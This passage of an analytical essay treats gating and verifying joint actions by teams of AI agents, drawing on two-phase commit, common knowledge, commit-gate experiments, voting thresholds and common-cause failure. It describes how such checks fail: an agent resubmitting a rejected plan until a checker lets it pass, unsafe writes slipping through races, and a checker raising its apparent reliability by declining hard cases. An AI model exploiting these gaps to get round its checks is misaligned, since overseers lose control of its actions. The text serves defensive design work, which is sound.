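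Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, replaced the single coordinator with a group of machines that agree on the decision by majority. Their protocol, Paxos Commit, does not block as long as a majority is working. According to The Morning Paper's summary, *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2016), 2*F* + 1 machines can tolerate *F* failures, so three can tolerate one. The majority only settles which decision is recorded, and a single no vote still aborts the transaction. An agent that loses contact with the majority must still wait, because no protocol can rule out blocking when messages may not arrive.

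### The coordinated attack

Gray also posed a puzzle that shows why. Two divisions of an army camp on two hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch. The first general sends "attack at dawn", but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second general therefore sends a confirmation, but doesn't know whether it arrived. If the first general confirms receiving it, he doesn't know whether his own confirmation arrived.

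Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a short proof that no exchange of messages is enough. Suppose some finite exchange works, and no shorter one does. Its last message might never arrive, so the plan must succeed without it. The generals could then leave that message out and have a shorter exchange that works, which contradicts the assumption that there was none. The problem remains even if every messenger gets through, because the generals cannot rely on that.

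Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain that the generals lack common knowledge. At the first level of group knowledge, everyone in the group knows a fact. At the second, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The fact is common knowledge if the group has every level of knowledge about it. In symbols, if E*φ* means that everyone knows *φ*, then *φ* is common knowledge when E*φ*, EE*φ*, EEE*φ* and so on are all true.

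The levels can make a practical difference, as an old puzzle about muddy children shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Both therefore know that somebody is muddy, but Alice doesn't know whether she is, so she can't be sure that Bob sees any mud. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy and asks each child whether they can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. Each child already knew what he announced, but without the public announcement they could have kept saying no forever. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

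Halpern's later article *A computer scientist looks at game theory* bases the impossibility on two theorems. The first is that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, it can never become common knowledge that a message has arrived. The second is that whenever the generals attack, the attack must be common knowledge between them. Generals who would not attack without any messages will therefore never attack.

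A Launch Director who gives the final go on a voice channel everyone is listening to is making a public announcement, much as the father does. A verdict passed from agent to agent is more like a series of private conversations. Sending it to all four agents at once over a network still isn't quite a public announcement, because each copy can be lost separately.

### What practical systems settle for

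Halpern and Moses show that practical systems cannot strictly reach common knowledge, but weaker kinds of coordination are often possible, such as all agents acting eventually or all acting within a fixed interval. Two-phase commit uses eventual coordination. All participants that reach a decision must reach the same one, but they may do so at different times, and a participant that has lost contact may stay undecided until somebody repairs the fault.

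Timeouts limit how long agents wait. A participant that has not voted can abort when its time runs out, and one that has voted yes asks the others for the outcome. But an agent cannot tell from silence whether another agent has crashed, the connection has failed or the answer is slow. A short timeout causes needless aborts, which are false no-gos, and a long one keeps the orders on hold. The right length is probably hard to choose for language-model agents, because one check may take them two seconds and the next two minutes.

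The joint action is decided once there is a binding record of the decision. In two-phase commit, the coordinator makes this record by writing "commit" in its log before it tells anyone. If it crashes before writing this, it finds no decision when it restarts and aborts. If it crashes after writing it, it finds the decision and can tell the others. If it sent the decision first and logged it afterwards, a crash in between could leave the application agent committed while the restarted coordinator aborts.

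The designers must also make some delay harmless. The generals' problem has no solution because a division that attacks alone, even briefly, is lost. The database agents can tolerate a delay because nobody writes to the database while the traffic agent holds back the orders. The application agent can therefore switch its programs ten seconds after the schema agent switches the format. When a joint action can't tolerate such a delay, repeating the messages makes it less likely that one agent will act alone, but can't rule it out.

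### Teams that keep each other informed

Two-phase commit handles one decision. A team that works together for hours needs to start many joint steps, and its members learn things on the way that may make a step pointless. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, encountered this with simulated helicopter pilots for military training. Each pilot was a separate program, and the programmers had written specific coordination plans, such as an instruction for a scout to report when it had finished scouting. This worked with two or three pilots. With more pilots and harder missions, the teams broke down in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996:

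- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and flew off towards the battle alone.
- The commander broke off an engagement and returned to base without telling its company, which stayed at the battle position.
- Some pilots never received their instructions, because the commander sent them while those pilots were busy with other tasks.
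- All the helicopters but one scout crashed or were shot down. The scout surveyed the battle position anyway and then waited for a company that no longer existed.
- Two companies shared the same radio channels by accident. Interference swallowed a commander's first message, and its company never moved.

These failures resemble those of distributed databases. The company waiting for the crashed scout was blocked, and the pilot that left early had committed alone. Tambe's team at first added a special plan for each failure, but could do so only after the failure had happened, and new failures kept occurring.

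Tambe then gave the pilots a general model of teamwork, STEAM, based on Cohen and Levesque's (1991) theory of joint intentions. Cohen and Levesque note that drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and signals without a common aim, whereas drivers in a convoy share an aim and so have duties to each other. In their theory, a team is jointly committed to a goal if its members mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved, mutually know that they all want it, and stay committed until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A member that privately discovers one of these three things may stop pursuing the goal, but must first try to make the discovery known to the whole team, as the commander would have had to do before flying home.

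STEAM's agents enter a joint commitment through a protocol Tambe calls "establish commitments." One agent asks the team to take on a goal, each of the others confirms or refuses, and the commitment exists only if all confirm. An agent whose message does not get through must resend it. These steps are close to two-phase commit, but a member's duty to report begins with its own request or confirmation, before the whole team has agreed. If the backup agent confirms at 01:50 and its disk fails at 01:55, it must tell the others at once, even if some of them have not yet confirmed.

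Two-phase commit has no message for withdrawing a yes, because a participant's yes is a promise it can keep. STEAM's rule suits conditions that no agent can promise will hold, though the warning may still arrive too late. The theory also requires mutual belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be mistaken. Agents that reported everything would overload their channels, so STEAM weighs the burden of sending a message against the harm that may follow if a teammate doesn't get it.

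### Why AI agents leave a long gap between check and action

A conventional program often reads a value and writes its result within milliseconds, while a language-model agent generates text for seconds or minutes between reading data and acting on it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reads a travel date of 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th, even though no part of the system has malfunctioned.

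Khan calls this a stale generation and measured it in sessions with gpt-4o, now an old model. It occurred in 1, 35 and 100 percent of sessions on three kinds of task. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce extremes, so the figures show how strongly the risk depends on the task, not how often it occurs in practice.

Two classical methods can prevent it. Locking stops other agents from changing the data until the agent using it has finished. Validation lets all agents work freely, but the system rejects a write if anything the agent read has since changed, and the agent has to start again. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on gpt-4o and up to 2.3 times as many on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Validation added about 8 percent overhead on one of the three tasks and made no clear difference on the others. Khan concludes that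 prevention adds less overhead than people commonly assume.

A go can also become invalid when another agent withdraws it. In another of Khan's experiments, a supervising agent could retract a plan that other agents were already building on. Across three model families, it did so in 0 to 44.5 percent of sessions. A system that tracked which work depended on which plan stopped the dependent work in all 120 sessions with a retraction.

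Some designs let agents act and repair the damage afterwards. Khan cites SagaLLM, which runs a compensating step, such as cancelling a hotel when the flight booking fails. A compensating step cannot recall an email, and a payment may be hard to get back. Joint actions that are hard to undo need a check that still holds when the agents commit.

### A live test with a forced race

The protection a check gives depends on where it comes relative to the write. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, using a real database and a second program that changed the data while agents were working. The agents proposed three kinds of operation: changing a database's format, switching the live data to a new snapshot, and restarting a failed job. Each operation had conditions to meet, such as a valid approval. Each of twelve task definitions ran three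 times under each of six circumstances, for 216 episodes. The researchers ran all 216 under each of eight policies for deciding whether to allow the action, starting from identical copies of the database.

In one policy, two different models examined the same cached copy of the data, and both had to approve. In another, one of the two models read the database afresh. A third kind of check, which the experimenters call a guard, was ordinary code that tested the conditions in the database. A partial guard tested the mechanical conditions but not approvals, while a full guard tested everything. A guard could run as a separate step before the write or inside the same transaction. Running it inside the transaction made it atomic, meaning that no other program could change the data between the test and the write.

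| Policy | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Two models, same cached copy | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one with a fresh read | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Partial guard, before the write | 16.2% | 80.6% |
| Partial guard, inside the write | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Two models with a fresh read, then partial guard inside the write | 2.8% | 41.2% |
| Choice of checks by age and health of the data, with partial guard inside the write | 4.2% | 68.5% |
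| Full guard, inside the write | 0% | 81.0% |

In 36 of the episodes, the experimenters forced a race by delaying the action until the second program had changed the data after the gate's last check. The change was harmless in some episodes and broke a condition in others. The two policies that relied on models alone each committed the same twelve unsafe actions. The pair with a fresh read committed no other unsafe actions in the experiment, for an overall rate of 5.6 percent (12 of 216). In the race, its evidence was accurate until just before the write. When the fresh read timed out, the vote blocked the action.

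The partial guard committed 16 unsafe actions in the race when it ran before the write and nine when it ran inside it. All nine were cases that it did not test for, such as a revoked approval. With only twelve task definitions, the difference could still be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. The models committed twelve unsafe actions, fewer than the guard that ran before the write, but this is no sign of better judgement because one of them rejected almost every change of format, safe or unsafe. Those rejections also explain why the votes completed so few tasks.

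The full guard inside the write let through no unsafe actions in 216 episodes, so the true rate under these conditions is probably below 1.4 percent. The experimenters classed an action as unsafe if its conditions did not hold at the moment of the write, and the full guard tested those same conditions at that moment. The result therefore confirms that the mechanism worked as designed, but not that the right conditions had been specified. The full guard also blocked no more safe work than the other guards.

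The forced race also does not show how often such collisions happen. In a smaller test, the second program wrote after a delay of up to 50 milliseconds, without being synchronised with the gate. Each policy met four races in 20 episodes, and three of them led to unsafe actions. The experimenters chose those delays too, so this test does not show the usual frequency either. Slower checks leave more time for a collision. The guards needed milliseconds, while a vote by two models typically took about six seconds, or 2.4 seconds without loading time. Adding another model to a chain may therefore catch more errors in the evidence but also make that evidence older by the time the agents act.

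In another case, which resembled the generals' problem, the database carried out the action but closed the connection without answering, so the client could not tell whether to try again. When each request carried a fixed identifier, the database recognised the 96 repeated requests and returned its earlier answer, and no action happened twice. Without identifiers, some repeated requests to switch the live snapshot took effect a second time.

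The experiment used only small models, with 4 to 10 billion parameters, running on one laptop. The database was on the same machine, and there was one competing program, which was not malicious. Larger models might judge the evidence better, but no model can take account of a change that happens after it has answered. This part of the result should hold more widely. The experiment did not test whether a full guard is feasible when a joint action spans several machines.

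### When the check cannot go inside the write

A check can run inside the write only if the system making the change can read every condition. That excludes conditions that need judgement, such as whether the old field "customer notes" belongs in the new field "delivery instructions". It also excludes facts that another system holds: the database cannot lock the disk that holds the backup copy, and an email server does not make sending depend on a row in somebody else's database. Zheng and colleagues built a larger simulated benchmark, mainly to compare varied models with varied sources of evidence. In it, 39 of 48 kinds of task allowed some check at the moment of the write, but those checks left out conditions of policy and integrity.

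One substitute is an expiry time, after which a go no longer counts. As an invented example, suppose each condition is broken on average once in 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, at a random moment. A go that is *t* minutes old is then invalid with a probability of about *t*/6,000. If the four database agents check one after another and each needs two minutes, their verdicts are six, four, two and zero minutes old when the last one comes in. These ages add up to twelve minutes, so the chance that at least one go is already invalid is about 1 in 500. If all four agents repeat a quick check ten seconds before the commit, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,000. The formula underestimates the risk if changes cluster, as they may when several teams choose the same quiet night for their work.

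An expiry time must be longer than the chain takes to finish, or the gate will never open. It also measures only age, so it can miss other problems. A go issued two seconds ago is invalid if the approval was withdrawn one second ago, and a new reading can come from an outdated copy. In the simulated benchmark, a gate that used expiry times let through unsafe actions in 19.6 percent of cases, against 44.2 percent with no gate. A gate that checked the conditions at the moment of the write, and left the case to a person when it couldn't, let through unsafe actions in 6.7 percent, but people had to decide 41 percent of the cases.

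Zheng and colleagues recommend tying each go to the exact proposal, the resource it concerns, and the versions of the evidence and rules behind it, and cancelling the go when any of these changes. This catches changes that an expiry time would miss, if each item has a version number that the gate can read. A second poll also takes little work, because a program can compare version numbers without asking the agents to judge everything again.

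A second poll that asks the agents again is less reliable than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues showed their small models fresh data from an independent source after an unsafe proposal and let them reconsider once, but 69.8 percent of the 192 proposals were still unsafe. The gate therefore has to be able to refuse an action, because informing the agent that proposed it may not be enough.

For the database move, each of the four conditions calls for a different arrangement:

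| Condition | How to keep it valid until the commit |
|---|---|
| Every old field has a place in the new format | The transaction that switches the format first checks that the old format still has the version number that the schema agent examined |
| The programs understand the new format | The coordinating program reads their version numbers again just before the switch, and the programs refuse to start on a format they do not know |
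| No order is half written | The traffic agent locks the orders from its yes vote until the decision, and the transaction checks once more |
| A tested backup copy exists | The coordinating program checks the copy's fingerprint and the change log again just before the switch |

The backup disk can still fail in the seconds between the last row's check and the switch. The company could keep a second copy on another disk, or leave the old tables untouched until morning. The old tables would let it reverse the move until then, although it would have to convert the night's new orders to the old format.

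## Turning many verdicts into one decision

Suppose the four database agents have delivered their verdicts, and every go verdict is still valid. The coordinating program needs a rule for combining them. Most of the gates described so far use the all-must-agree rule. It suits some sets of checks better than others, and it can block many good actions.

The calculations in this section assume that checkers err independently, meaning that one checker's miss doesn't change the chance that the next will miss too. This is optimistic for AI checkers, so the results are best treated as an upper limit on what a given number of checkers could achieve.

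### Repeated checks

Suppose three checkers examine the same conversion script and make errors independently. Each says go to 10 percent of faulty scripts (its false-go rate) and no-go to 5 percent of sound ones (its false no-go rate). If all three must say go, a faulty script passes only when all three miss the fault, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of cases. If a single go is enough, a faulty script passes unless all three catch the fault. That lets through 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent of faulty scripts, compared with 10 percent for one checker alone.

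An m-of-n rule lies between these extremes and lets the action proceed if at least *m* of *n* checkers say go. If each says go with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *j* gos is C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* checkers out of *n*. Adding this up from *j* = *m* to *j* = *n* gives the chance that the gate opens. With *p* = 0.10 for a faulty script and 0.95 for a sound one, the error rates are:

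| Rule | False go | False no-go |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| All 10 | one in ten billion | 40.1% |

When ten checkers must all agree, the gate holds back about 40 percent of good actions. The false-go rate in that row is too low to be believable for real checkers, because even a slight tendency to miss the same faults would make the actual rate much higher.

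For a fixed number of checkers, a stricter rule always reduces false gos but increases false no-gos. Adding checkers can reduce both. Requiring four gos out of five gives fewer errors of each kind than requiring three out of three. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Christensen and Knudsen (2010) found something similar for organisations, where intermediate structures can reach combinations of errors that neither extreme can, but have to consult more people.

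A single error rate is therefore a poor measure of a gate. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, points out that a gate rejecting everything never gives a false go but is worthless. A gate that accepts everything is worse because it also issues a receipt for each action.

### Divided checks

With divided checks, a fault can get through if the one agent responsible for checking it misses it. The schema agent misses a fault in the conversion script 10 percent of the time, and the other three agents, whose own conditions are in order, all say go 86 percent of the time, so the gate opens in 8.6 percent of cases. This is below 10 percent only because the other agents sometimes wrongly object to something else. With ten divided checks, the figure would fall to 6.3 percent, but the gate would hold 40 percent of good nights.

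An m-of-n rule works badly when only one agent is likely to detect a fault. Suppose the company gets tired of false no-gos and accepts three gos out of four. When the script is faulty, the schema agent usually objects but the other three usually outvote it, so the gate opens for 87 percent of faulty scripts. This is why a launch poll should require every station to agree, since a station that objects may be the only one able to see the danger.

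The company could combine the two kinds of rule by assigning three checkers to each of the four conditions, requiring two gos out of three on each condition, and requiring all four conditions to pass. The chance of a false go on a faulty script falls from 8.6 to 2.7 percent, and the chance of holding a good night falls from 18.5 to 2.9 percent. This takes twelve checkers instead of four, and it works only to the extent that the three checkers on each condition err independently.

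### Approval in series or approval by any one

Which of the two errors to avoid depends on how much harm each does. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985; final version 1986) analysed this using two simplified models of an organisation. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau evaluates each project and forwards those it approves to a higher bureau, which must also approve them. This is a chain under the all-must-agree rule. In a polyarchy, two firms work side by side, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other, so a single go is enough.

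If each evaluator approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*². The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is positive for both good and bad projects, so the polyarchy accepts more of each. It is the better arrangement if the extra good projects outweigh the extra bad ones.

Let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *L* the loss from a false go, and *G* the loss from a false no-go. Let *f* and *a* be each evaluator's rates of false gos and false no-gos. Approval in series is better when

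*b* × *L* × *f*(1 − *f*) > (1 − *b*) × *G* × *a*(1 − *a*).

With the rates used above (*f* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.05), the case for a second approval weakens sharply as the share of bad proposals falls. If half the proposals are bad, series approval is better when a false go causes more than about half the loss of a false no-go. If one in ten is bad, a false go has to cause more than 4.75 times the loss, and if one in a hundred is bad, more than about 52 times.

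In the first version of their paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible. They were thinking of whole economies, in which a bad product loses some money and a good idea that everybody rejects is lost for good. For a joint action that is hard to undo, a false go usually does more harm than a false no-go. A false no-go on the database move wastes one night, while a false go may destroy the customer records, so *L* could easily be thousands of times *G*.

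Allowing resubmission can also let more faulty plans through. In the model, neither firm evaluates the same project twice, but an AI agent that receives a no-go can resubmit its plan within seconds. If each verdict is independent of the last, a faulty plan submitted ten times to one checker with a 10 percent false-go rate will pass at least once 65 percent of the time. With three such checkers who must all agree, it will pass about 1 percent of the time, ten times the rate for a single submission. Resubmission thus turns a chain into something closer to a polyarchy, and a gate should refuse a plan that has not changed since its last no-go unless somebody has shown that the no-go was wrong.

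(Readers who go to the sources should watch the labels. Sah and Stiglitz call the rejection of a good project a Type I error, whereas *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses that name for accepting a bad one.)

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) emphasises that a chain and a committee under the all-must-agree rule make the same decisions but do different amounts of work. In a committee, every member evaluates every proposal, while a chain stops at the first no-go. With three checkers as above, a chain needs on average 1.1 checks for a faulty script and 2.85 for a sound one. If nearly all proposals are sound, the chain saves hardly any checking and takes longer than the committee.

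### How much each go is worth

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a formula for how much an independent checker adds to confidence in an action. It uses odds instead of probabilities. If an action is safe with probability *P*, the odds that it is safe are *P*/(1 − *P*), so a probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. When a checker says go, the odds are multiplied by

Λ = (chance of a go if the action is safe) / (chance of a go if it is unsafe).

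This is Bayes' rule. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so each go verdict adds log Λ to the log odds, and the contributions of independent gates sum. A checker that returns go equally often for safe and unsafe actions has Λ = 1 and adds log 1 = 0, no matter how many copies of it are run.

Suppose an action is as likely to be safe as unsafe before any check, and each gate accepts every safe action and 30 percent of unsafe ones. Then Λ = 1/0.3 = 3.33, and each go verdict adds ln 3.33 = 1.20 to the log odds that the action is safe.

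| Gates passed | Log-odds | Odds that the action is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 3.3 to 1 | 76.9% |
| 3 | 3.61 | 37 to 1 | 97.4% |
| 5 | 6.02 | 412 to 1 | 99.8% |

These checkers are fairly poor, but passing five of them still raises a probability of 50 percent to 99.8 percent. Reaching a probability of 1 − *δ* from even odds takes log((1 − *δ*)/*δ*)/log Λ gates, rounded up, which is six gates for 99.9 percent and eight for 99.99 percent. If the gates err independently, long chains are efficient because the number of gates grows only with the logarithm of the safety required. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) replaces the formula for gates that tend to miss the same things.

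With the earlier rates of 10 and 5 percent, each go multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and each no-go divides them by 0.90/0.05 = 18. The action is worth taking when the final odds exceed *L*/*G*, the loss from a false go divided by the loss from a false no-go. If 99 in 100 proposals are sound, the odds start at 99 to 1. Two gos and one no-go raise them to about 496 to 1, so an objection from one of three checkers should stop the action only if the loss from a false go is more than about 496 times the loss from a false no-go.

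The same reasoning gives the best rule for any costs:

| Cost of a false go, in false no-gos | Best rule for three checkers |
|---|---|
| 0.02 to 3 | Any one go |
| 3 to 496 | Two of three |
| 496 to about 85,000 | All three |
| More than about 85,000 | Do not act, even on three gos |

Sah and Stiglitz derived this threshold for committees of any size in the 1988 paper. A simple majority is best if each evaluator is equally prone to both errors and a project picked at random would just break even. The number of gos required should rise with the size of the committee, but more slowly. For example, if a false go on the database move does as much harm as 1,000 lost nights, a committee of three checkers should require three gos and a committee of five should require four.

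As the last row of the table shows, approval from three fallible checkers cannot justify an action if a mistake would be harmful enough. The company then needs better checks or a way to make the action reversible.

Like Sah and Stiglitz's work, all of this assumes that each checker's error rates are fixed. But a checker who knows that everybody must agree may answer differently from one who decides alone.

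### A missing verdict is not a no-go

Real checkers sometimes return nothing, and Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) found in *VIVA LA VIDA* that this can cause serious trouble under a strict rule. They built a system of language models to search for a proof in coding theory about what fraction of erasures a code can survive when two people exchange bits and an adversary erases some of them. The answer is known only to lie between 3/5 and 2/3. Whenever the system reported a complete proof, three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) reviewed it, and all three had to approve. The gate was fail-closed, so it recorded an error or an unreadable answer as a refusal.

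In three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, twelve attempts reached the reviewers and none passed. In ten, the Claude reviewer made no usable judgement, eight times because the software could not read its output and twice because the connection to the model failed. Even a perfect proof could not have passed in those cases. The runs finished normally, nobody received an alert, and the stored result looked exactly like a rejection on the merits.

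The fault probably changed none of the outcomes. The GPT reviewer returned a judgement on all twelve attempts and approved none, so they would have failed anyway. But the system could no longer detect a success, which was the purpose of running it.

The same reviewers also showed the value of a second opinion. Three times, the Gemini reviewer approved an argument that the answer is exactly 2/3, and the GPT reviewer rejected it. Gemini called one of these arguments "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced three solutions to an open problem. Any rule that required more than one go verdict would have stopped them, so these cases don't favor the all-must-agree rule over other rules of that kind.

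Twelve reviews on one problem are too few to estimate any rate. It is reasonable to assume that the GPT reviewer was right about the three disputed arguments, but no expert examined them. Xu and colleagues also did not test whether a second review by the same model would have disagreed as often, so the experiment cannot show that the benefit came from using a different model.

The odds explain why an abstention needs its own entry in the record. With the rates used above, two gos multiply the odds of safety by about 90. If the third checker says no-go, the overall factor drops to 5. If the third checker crashed for a reason unrelated to the action, the factor stays at 90, since the crash is no evidence either way. (A checker that tends to crash on unusually large scripts is a different matter, because large scripts may also be riskier.) Under the all-must-agree rule the gate stays shut in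 both cases, but the next step differs. For the database move, the coordinating program could respond like this:

| Record | Response |
|---|---|
| Go | Count it |
| No-go, with a reason | Hold the move; somebody examines the condition |
| Abstention: the agent could not complete a check | Hold the move; repair the tool or give the check to a standby agent |
| No answer, or an unreadable one | Hold the move; ask once more, then alert the operator |

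Xu and colleagues suggest storing abstentions and rejections in separate fields and raising an error immediately when a combined verdict contains an abstention. It would also help to count how many times in a row each checker has returned nothing usable. A checker that reaches five is broken, and the system should alert the operator before using it again.

Missing verdicts also add to the false no-gos. If each of ten checkers fails to answer 2 percent of the time, a fail-closed gate under the all-must-agree rule holds 18 percent of actions for that reason alone. If each checker also returns a false no-go on 5 percent of good actions, the gate holds about half of all good actions.

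Leaving silent checkers out of the count is safe only if the rule still requires a fixed number of gos. Under a rule such as "a majority of those who answered", one go and two crashes would open the gate. When each checker examines a different condition, leaving one out is never safe, because no other checker has examined its condition. A checker can also raise its reliability, the share of its answers that are right, by declining every hard case. Aksu therefore separates reliability from coverage, the share of cases the checker answers.

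Verdicts can also lose their meaning later, when their reasons are stored without them. The proof system kept a shared library of useful statements from earlier proofs and reviews. In most of the reviews the model rejected the proof, so the statements taken from them often served to refute something. Of the 93 statements added, 24 came from reviews, and the library stored these without the arguments they belonged to. One corrected a faulty calculation, but a later agent would have read it as an established result. About 12 percent of the library's answers to the proof-writing agents cited at least one statement from a review, though nobody measured whether this did any harm. Agents in a chain that pass on the reasons for a no-go should likewise pass on the no-go itself.

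### When most no-gos are wrong

If unsafe actions are rare, most no-gos will be false even when the checkers are good. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposals are unsafe. One checker with the usual rates stops 90 of these, along with 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 15 percent of its no-gos are right. If three checkers must all approve a proposal, they stop practically every unsafe one, but also about 1,400 safe ones, and fewer than 7 percent of their no-gos are right. The stricter gate is safer but looks less credible to the people it delays, who may be quicker to look for a way around it.

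Nguyen and Tran (2026) report an extreme case in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*. Agents in their system can only propose that a task is complete, and a separate verifier decides whether to accept the claim. Nguyen and Tran also ran a second, rule-based checker in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. Of 2,044 samples, this checker would have passed 1,526, all correctly. It would have blocked the other 518, but only two of those blocks (0.39 percent) were correct. They sensibly did not give it the power to block.

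The rarity of real faults explains only part of this. With two real faults in about 2,000 samples, even a checker with a 5 percent false no-go rate would raise about 100 false alarms. This one raised 516, a quarter of all samples. But the published counts suggest the 0.39 percent figure may be too low. Only 1,548 samples had a final outcome, and the checker's verdict differed from that outcome in just 22 of them, so it seems nobody established whether most of the blocked cases were sound.

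The study doesn't support much beyond that, because two real faults are too few to show that the checker would catch others. The data on the main verifier are similarly limited. It accepted 1,791 of 1,800 claims, but nearly all of these came from tests and drills, mostly from a single burst of activity. Only 17 came from real work. The verifier blocked eight of those, and the log gives no reason beyond "blocked", so nobody can tell whether it was right to block them.

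False no-gos also accumulate when a checker can stop a long task after any step. If a checker wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound steps, independently each time, it will stop 64 percent of sound 20-step tasks. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by setting one stopping threshold for the whole task. The method takes finished runs with known outcomes, converts the checker's scores up to each step into a measure of how strongly they indicate failure, and records the highest value each successful run reached. It sets the threshold above nearly all of these values. In tests on six datasets with three agents, this kept false alarms closer to the chosen rate than simpler methods did and caught more failing runs.

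The method can hold false alarms to 5 percent with 95 percent confidence using as few as 59 successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues note that one can swap the roles of successful and failed runs to limit missed failures instead, but a gate on dangerous actions would then need many more examples. By the same formula, supporting a false-go rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 unsafe examples, far more than a company would have from moving its database twice. The company can plant faults in test copies, though these may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

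The gate itself is worth testing, because it is also software and can have bugs. In the customer-service experiment on premature commitments, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found no effect of the gates that survived correction for multiple comparisons, and the strongest trend was toward the gates making matters worse. Records of individual episodes traced the problem to a flaw in the evidence summary that the program prepared for the checker, which showed up when the retail tools returned long outputs. The overall error rates could not have revealed this flaw.

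### With and without a central check

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared groups of agents with and without a central check. They ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The six task sets included financial analysis, software repair and planning in Minecraft. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked the results before combining them. All arrangements had the same total reasoning budget.

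The figures that people are most likely to quote from this study are that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones only 4.4 times. They sound like error rates, but Kim and colleagues estimated them from the text that agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that ended in failure differed far less:

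| Arrangement | "Amplification" in the working record | Tasks completed | Extra use of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | – |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Agents debating as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |
| Coordinator and debate | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |

Based on completion rates, independent agents failed about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, while centralised agents failed about as often. The amplification figure no longer helped predict success once the analysis accounted for other properties of the arrangements, such as efficiency.

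So a central check was better than no check, but on average it only brought the group back to the level of one agent working alone. The results varied widely by task. Centralised groups scored 81 percent higher than a single agent in financial analysis, where the work divides naturally into parts, and 50 percent lower in the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

The comparison is only indirect evidence about gates. The coordinator both planned and checked the work, so the study cannot separate the two effects, and the agents were solving tasks, not deciding whether to act. The independent groups had no rule for combining their answers. A two-of-three vote on the same answers might have done better, but Kim and colleagues did not include one.

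## Why redundant safeguards fail together

If three checkers each miss one faulty script in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. John von Neumann used this kind of multiplication in a 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. In a simple form of his scheme, three copies of a component carry out the same step and a majority vote decides the result. If each copy errs independently with probability *q*, the majority errs with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, so an error rate of 1 in 100 falls to about 3 in 10,000.

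The part that takes the vote can also fail, which limits how reliable the result can be. The formula multiplies *q* by itself, which is correct only if the copies err independently. Independence is a reasonable assumption for parts that misfire at random, but two copies of a program with the same bug will both fail on any input that triggers it.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once through one cause. For example, a flood may drown both emergency pumps, or a technician may set both gauges wrongly. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have used a simple model in which a single number, β, stands for the share of a component's failures that come from such a cause and therefore hit every copy. If each component fails with probability *p*, the chance that both copies fail is approximately

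β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term is the shared failure, and the second is the chance that both fail separately.

Suppose the company in the database example keeps two backup copies, and each is unreadable on one night in 1,000 (an invented figure):

| β | Two copies both fail | Share due to the common cause | Three copies all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
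| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 98% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |

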